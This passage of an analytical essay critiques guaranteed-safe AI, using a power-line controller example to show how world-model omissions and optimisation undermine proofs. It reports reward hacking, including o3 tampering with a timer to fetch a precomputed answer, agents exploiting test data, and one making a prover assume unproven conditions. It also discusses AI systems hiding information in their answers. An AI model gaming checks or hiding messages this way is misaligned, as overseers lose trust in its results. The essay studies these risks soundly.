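The company could widen the interval by raising its upper limit to 4.37, so that D stays within the limit 99.9% of the time. The highest permitted load would then be 2.37 units below average. Customers' demand is that low less than 1% of the time, so the controller would have to cut the load almost constantly. If someone thought of the weather and installed an air thermometer, the interval would have to cover only the remaining noise, and the permitted load on an average day would rise to 1.09 units below average. In this example, the company can keep the line safe without identifying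 the missing variable, but it needs to identify it to deliver a useful amount of electricity.

Taking the interval's width from old records is also risky. Suppose the company had kept its slope of 1.6 and set the limit at 3.96, which 99.9% of its old residuals satisfied. The verifier would then permit loads of up to −1.22. If the controller held the load there in all weather, the line would exceed its ceiling 1.1% of the time, about 11 times the 0.1% expected from the records, because the old slope includes part of the effect of the air's heat.

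No interval on line temperature can account for harm to the hospital's patients, because the specification doesn't mention them. A wider interval increases the danger to them, since it forces the controller to cut more power. A cautious world model therefore isn't necessarily safe, because extra caution about a harm in the specification can worsen one that was left out.

### Intervals for people and viruses

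Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people nondeterministically, by including a set of possible behaviours in the world model. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret, and point out that such a model would itself be a very capable AI system. If the set of behaviours for other drivers includes aggressive driving, the guarantee still holds when drivers become more aggressive.

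However, the set cannot include everything people can do. Some drivers could deliberately ram the car, and no controller can prevent every such collision. The modellers have to exclude some behaviour, and each exclusion is an assumption that may be false.

In Ammann's example from biology, a screening program could check whether a virus can infect humans by comparing each protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. It would reject the virus if any pair might let the virus enter a cell. The program wouldn't need to simulate a human body, and it would be allowed to err on the side of caution by rejecting some useful gene therapies. This is a good use of over-approximation, but it covers only one pathway to harm. A DNA sequence that made ordinary bacteria produce a toxin could pass the check without any protein entering a human cell.

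### Guarantees for every possible world

Level 5 has no world model, so no cause can be left out of it. Instead, the specification has to hold in all possible worlds.

A developer can prove some useful properties in this way. For instance, a proof might establish that the power line's controller never requests a load above 0.5, whatever its sensor readings, because this property concerns only the program's output. But a verifier can't certify that the line never exceeds its ceiling, because no controller can ensure this in every possible world. Whatever the load, the line will overheat if the air is hot enough.

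Even the proof about the controller's output excludes some possible worlds. It assumes that the computer carries out the program as written, which may not hold if neighbouring memory cells disturb each other. "All possible worlds" therefore has to mean all environments in which a working computer might operate. This limits level 5 mostly to claims about what a system outputs, rather than the effects of those outputs, which make up most of the harms that motivate guaranteed-safe AI.

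### The probability that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model, and they give a simple formula for this. Suppose that a proof covers n steps, and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The real system then satisfies the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The guaranteed probability shrinks quickly over many steps. If ε is 0.001 and the proof covers 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is 37%. To reach 99% over those 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps. A controller that makes a decision every minute takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 hours. For a 99% guarantee over a whole year, the model could make no more than about one error in 52 million steps.

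The result is a lower limit, since many errors in a model do no harm. But it holds only if ε limits the probability of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 steps will go wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one. The probability of an error at any particular step is still 0.001, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 without an error is zero instead of 37%.

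Omissions often behave in the opposite way. If there is a 5% chance that a model lacks an important cause, and that cause would affect every step, then the chance of no error is 95% whether there is one step or a million. If the missing cause is dormant, more successful steps under unchanged conditions may not raise that figure much. In this case ε is a judgement about whether the model is complete, which is the question the company needed to answer.

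An engineer could try to estimate ε from experience. If a model has made no errors in N independent steps, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.00001 would therefore take about 300,000 steps without an error. That is 208 days of minute-by-minute readings, if they were all independent, or more than 800 years at one independent reading per day. The engineer would also have to recognise every error, including any that didn't affect the sensors.

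### Controllers that seek out errors

An error rate measured in ordinary use may be far too low for a system that optimises against the model. Suppose a controller chooses among 1,000 plans, and each has a 0.1% chance of being one that the model wrongly predicts will be both safe and extremely profitable. A controller that chose at random would pick such a plan 0.1% of the time, but one that chose the highest predicted profit would pick one whenever any existed, which is 63% of the time. It would do so without detecting the model's error or trying to deceive anyone.

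Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop doing so when an AI system optimises for it. A safety specification may therefore need to be very accurate. The same reasoning applies to the world model, because the controller searches for actions whose predicted consequences are good.

An early example comes from *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and it learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing any. In the least random version of the model, it survived for 2,086 time steps on average. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random, the agent survived for 918 steps in the model but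 1,092 in the real game. This supports the case for including uncertainty in a world model, since the added randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit.

More recent evidence mostly concerns tests and scoring programs. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt to speed up a program, o3 wrote code that interfered with the timer and retrieved the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed. On a larger set of other tasks, o3 exploited the scoring in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR thought the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because they let the model see the scoring code.

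Two AI agents behaved similarly in 2026. One, which Krentsel and colleagues had asked to speed up a key-value store, exploited predictable test data. The other, in Philipp's project, told a prover to assume conditions that it could not prove. None of these cases involved a world model with a verified controller, so they don't measure how often such a controller would exploit its model. But a test suite is also a simplified model of what people want from a program, and these agents found where it was wrong. The world model in guaranteed-safe AI is meant to be open to inspection, and METR's comparison suggests that a visible target may be easier to exploit.

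Optimisation does no damage if the model is a sound abstraction, because there are no errors to find. But if the model is unsound in even a few states, a capable optimiser may reach them much more often than chance would suggest. For such a system, a small measured ε is therefore a poor substitute for a convincing argument that the interval is wide enough.

### Objections and replies

The argument over guaranteed-safe AI is partly about how ambitious its claims are. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, and that it will soon be technically feasible. Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds think this promises far too much.

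Dickson's central objection, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, is that a proof can only apply to a "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" representation of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor would not fail. He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions in enough detail, and expects guarantees to cover short periods at best.

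Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model. She replies that detailed starting conditions are essential only for exact predictions, and that a model that allows a range of values can work with much less detail. She also denies that complete certainty and a rough estimate are the only options. A proof can show that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of exceeding a certain temperature is at most 1%. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate will approach the right value as the computer runs longer.

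This answers the objection that all proofs claim certainty, but not the objection that the model may be missing something, because a proven limit of 1% still depends on the model. One of Ammann's own examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which represented the contact between the rubber and the ball with three extra springs. The robot beat many human players, but she notes that nobody had certified how much the springs might differ from real rubber. She would rely on a monitor to detect a discrepancy and switch to a backup controller.

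Ammann argues that a guarantee can be useful even if it expires soon. An advanced controller might only need to prove that the system will still be recoverable after its next two steps, so that a simpler controller could take over. This reduces the number of steps during which an error in the model can do harm. But the proof that the system is recoverable also relies on a model, which may omit the same cause.

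Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and maintains a popular program for testing software, but he thinks guaranteed-safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because the developer still has to convince others that the world model matches reality. He would rather developers spent that time examining specific threats directly. Our knowledge of reality is also incomplete. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products are safe for humans, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

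Hatfield-Dodds is right that the hard question moves to the world model. Moving it still has some value, because a proof can cover combinations of known causes that no team could check by hand, which leaves people more time to examine the assumptions. But this helps only if they use that time to look for omissions, and a proof can also discourage them from looking, as the WPA2 proof probably did.

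Ammann also repeats Dalrymple and colleagues' point that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions. This is a fair response to anyone who prefers test results alone, because tests also assume that future conditions will resemble the tested ones. It is a weaker response to Hatfield-Dodds, who wants developers to combine several methods and not exaggerate any of them. Even if two approaches both depend on assumptions, the word "guarantee" may suit one better than the other.

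In a later comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for people who believed they had a guarantee. That objection holds if the guarantee is unconditional. But if the line is guaranteed to stay cool only as long as other causes add at most a stated amount of heat, there is good reason to monitor that amount. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, so the conditional reading is closer to their method. The company should then tell the public the condition as well as the guarantee.

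Human psychology is a difficult case for both sides. Ammann wants to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit the people they talk to, and another commenter asked how anyone could over-approximate the ways a person might be persuaded. Ammann would instead limit what the AI system can communicate, by requiring a proof that its answer is the only correct one. If 1,024 power schedules are acceptable, the choice among them could carry 10 bits of hidden information. If only one is acceptable, the AI system can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer.

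This is an ingenious way to restrict a pathway that nobody can model, although the timing of the answer could also carry information. It works only for tasks with a unique solution. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots and thinks it best suited to areas that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. A claim limited to such areas is narrower than Tegmark and Omohundro's and much more plausible.

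### A guarantee that the evidence supports

An honest guarantee would keep what the company has proved separate from what it has measured or assumed. For the power line, it might read:

> For the next 24 hours, the controller will request a load at least 2.4 units below average. The line will not exceed its ceiling if the equipment carries out these requests, each unit of load removed cools the line by at least one unit, and all other causes together add at most 4.4 units of heat. In trials on similar lines, other causes added more than 4.4 units in 9 of 10,000 readings. The trials did not include a heatwave. This guarantee covers the temperature of the line and no other effect of the controller.

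A verifier could prove the first sentence, about the controller's program, without a model of the weather, and could prove the second by simple arithmetic. The third sentence is an estimate, and converting it into a probability for the whole day requires knowing how closely successive readings are related. The monitor should track the heat from other causes and withdraw the guarantee if that heat approaches 4.4 units.

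The company could write the last sentence without thinking of the hospital. A doctor who read it might ask what else the controller does when it keeps the load that low, a question that the phrase "provably safe" would not have prompted.
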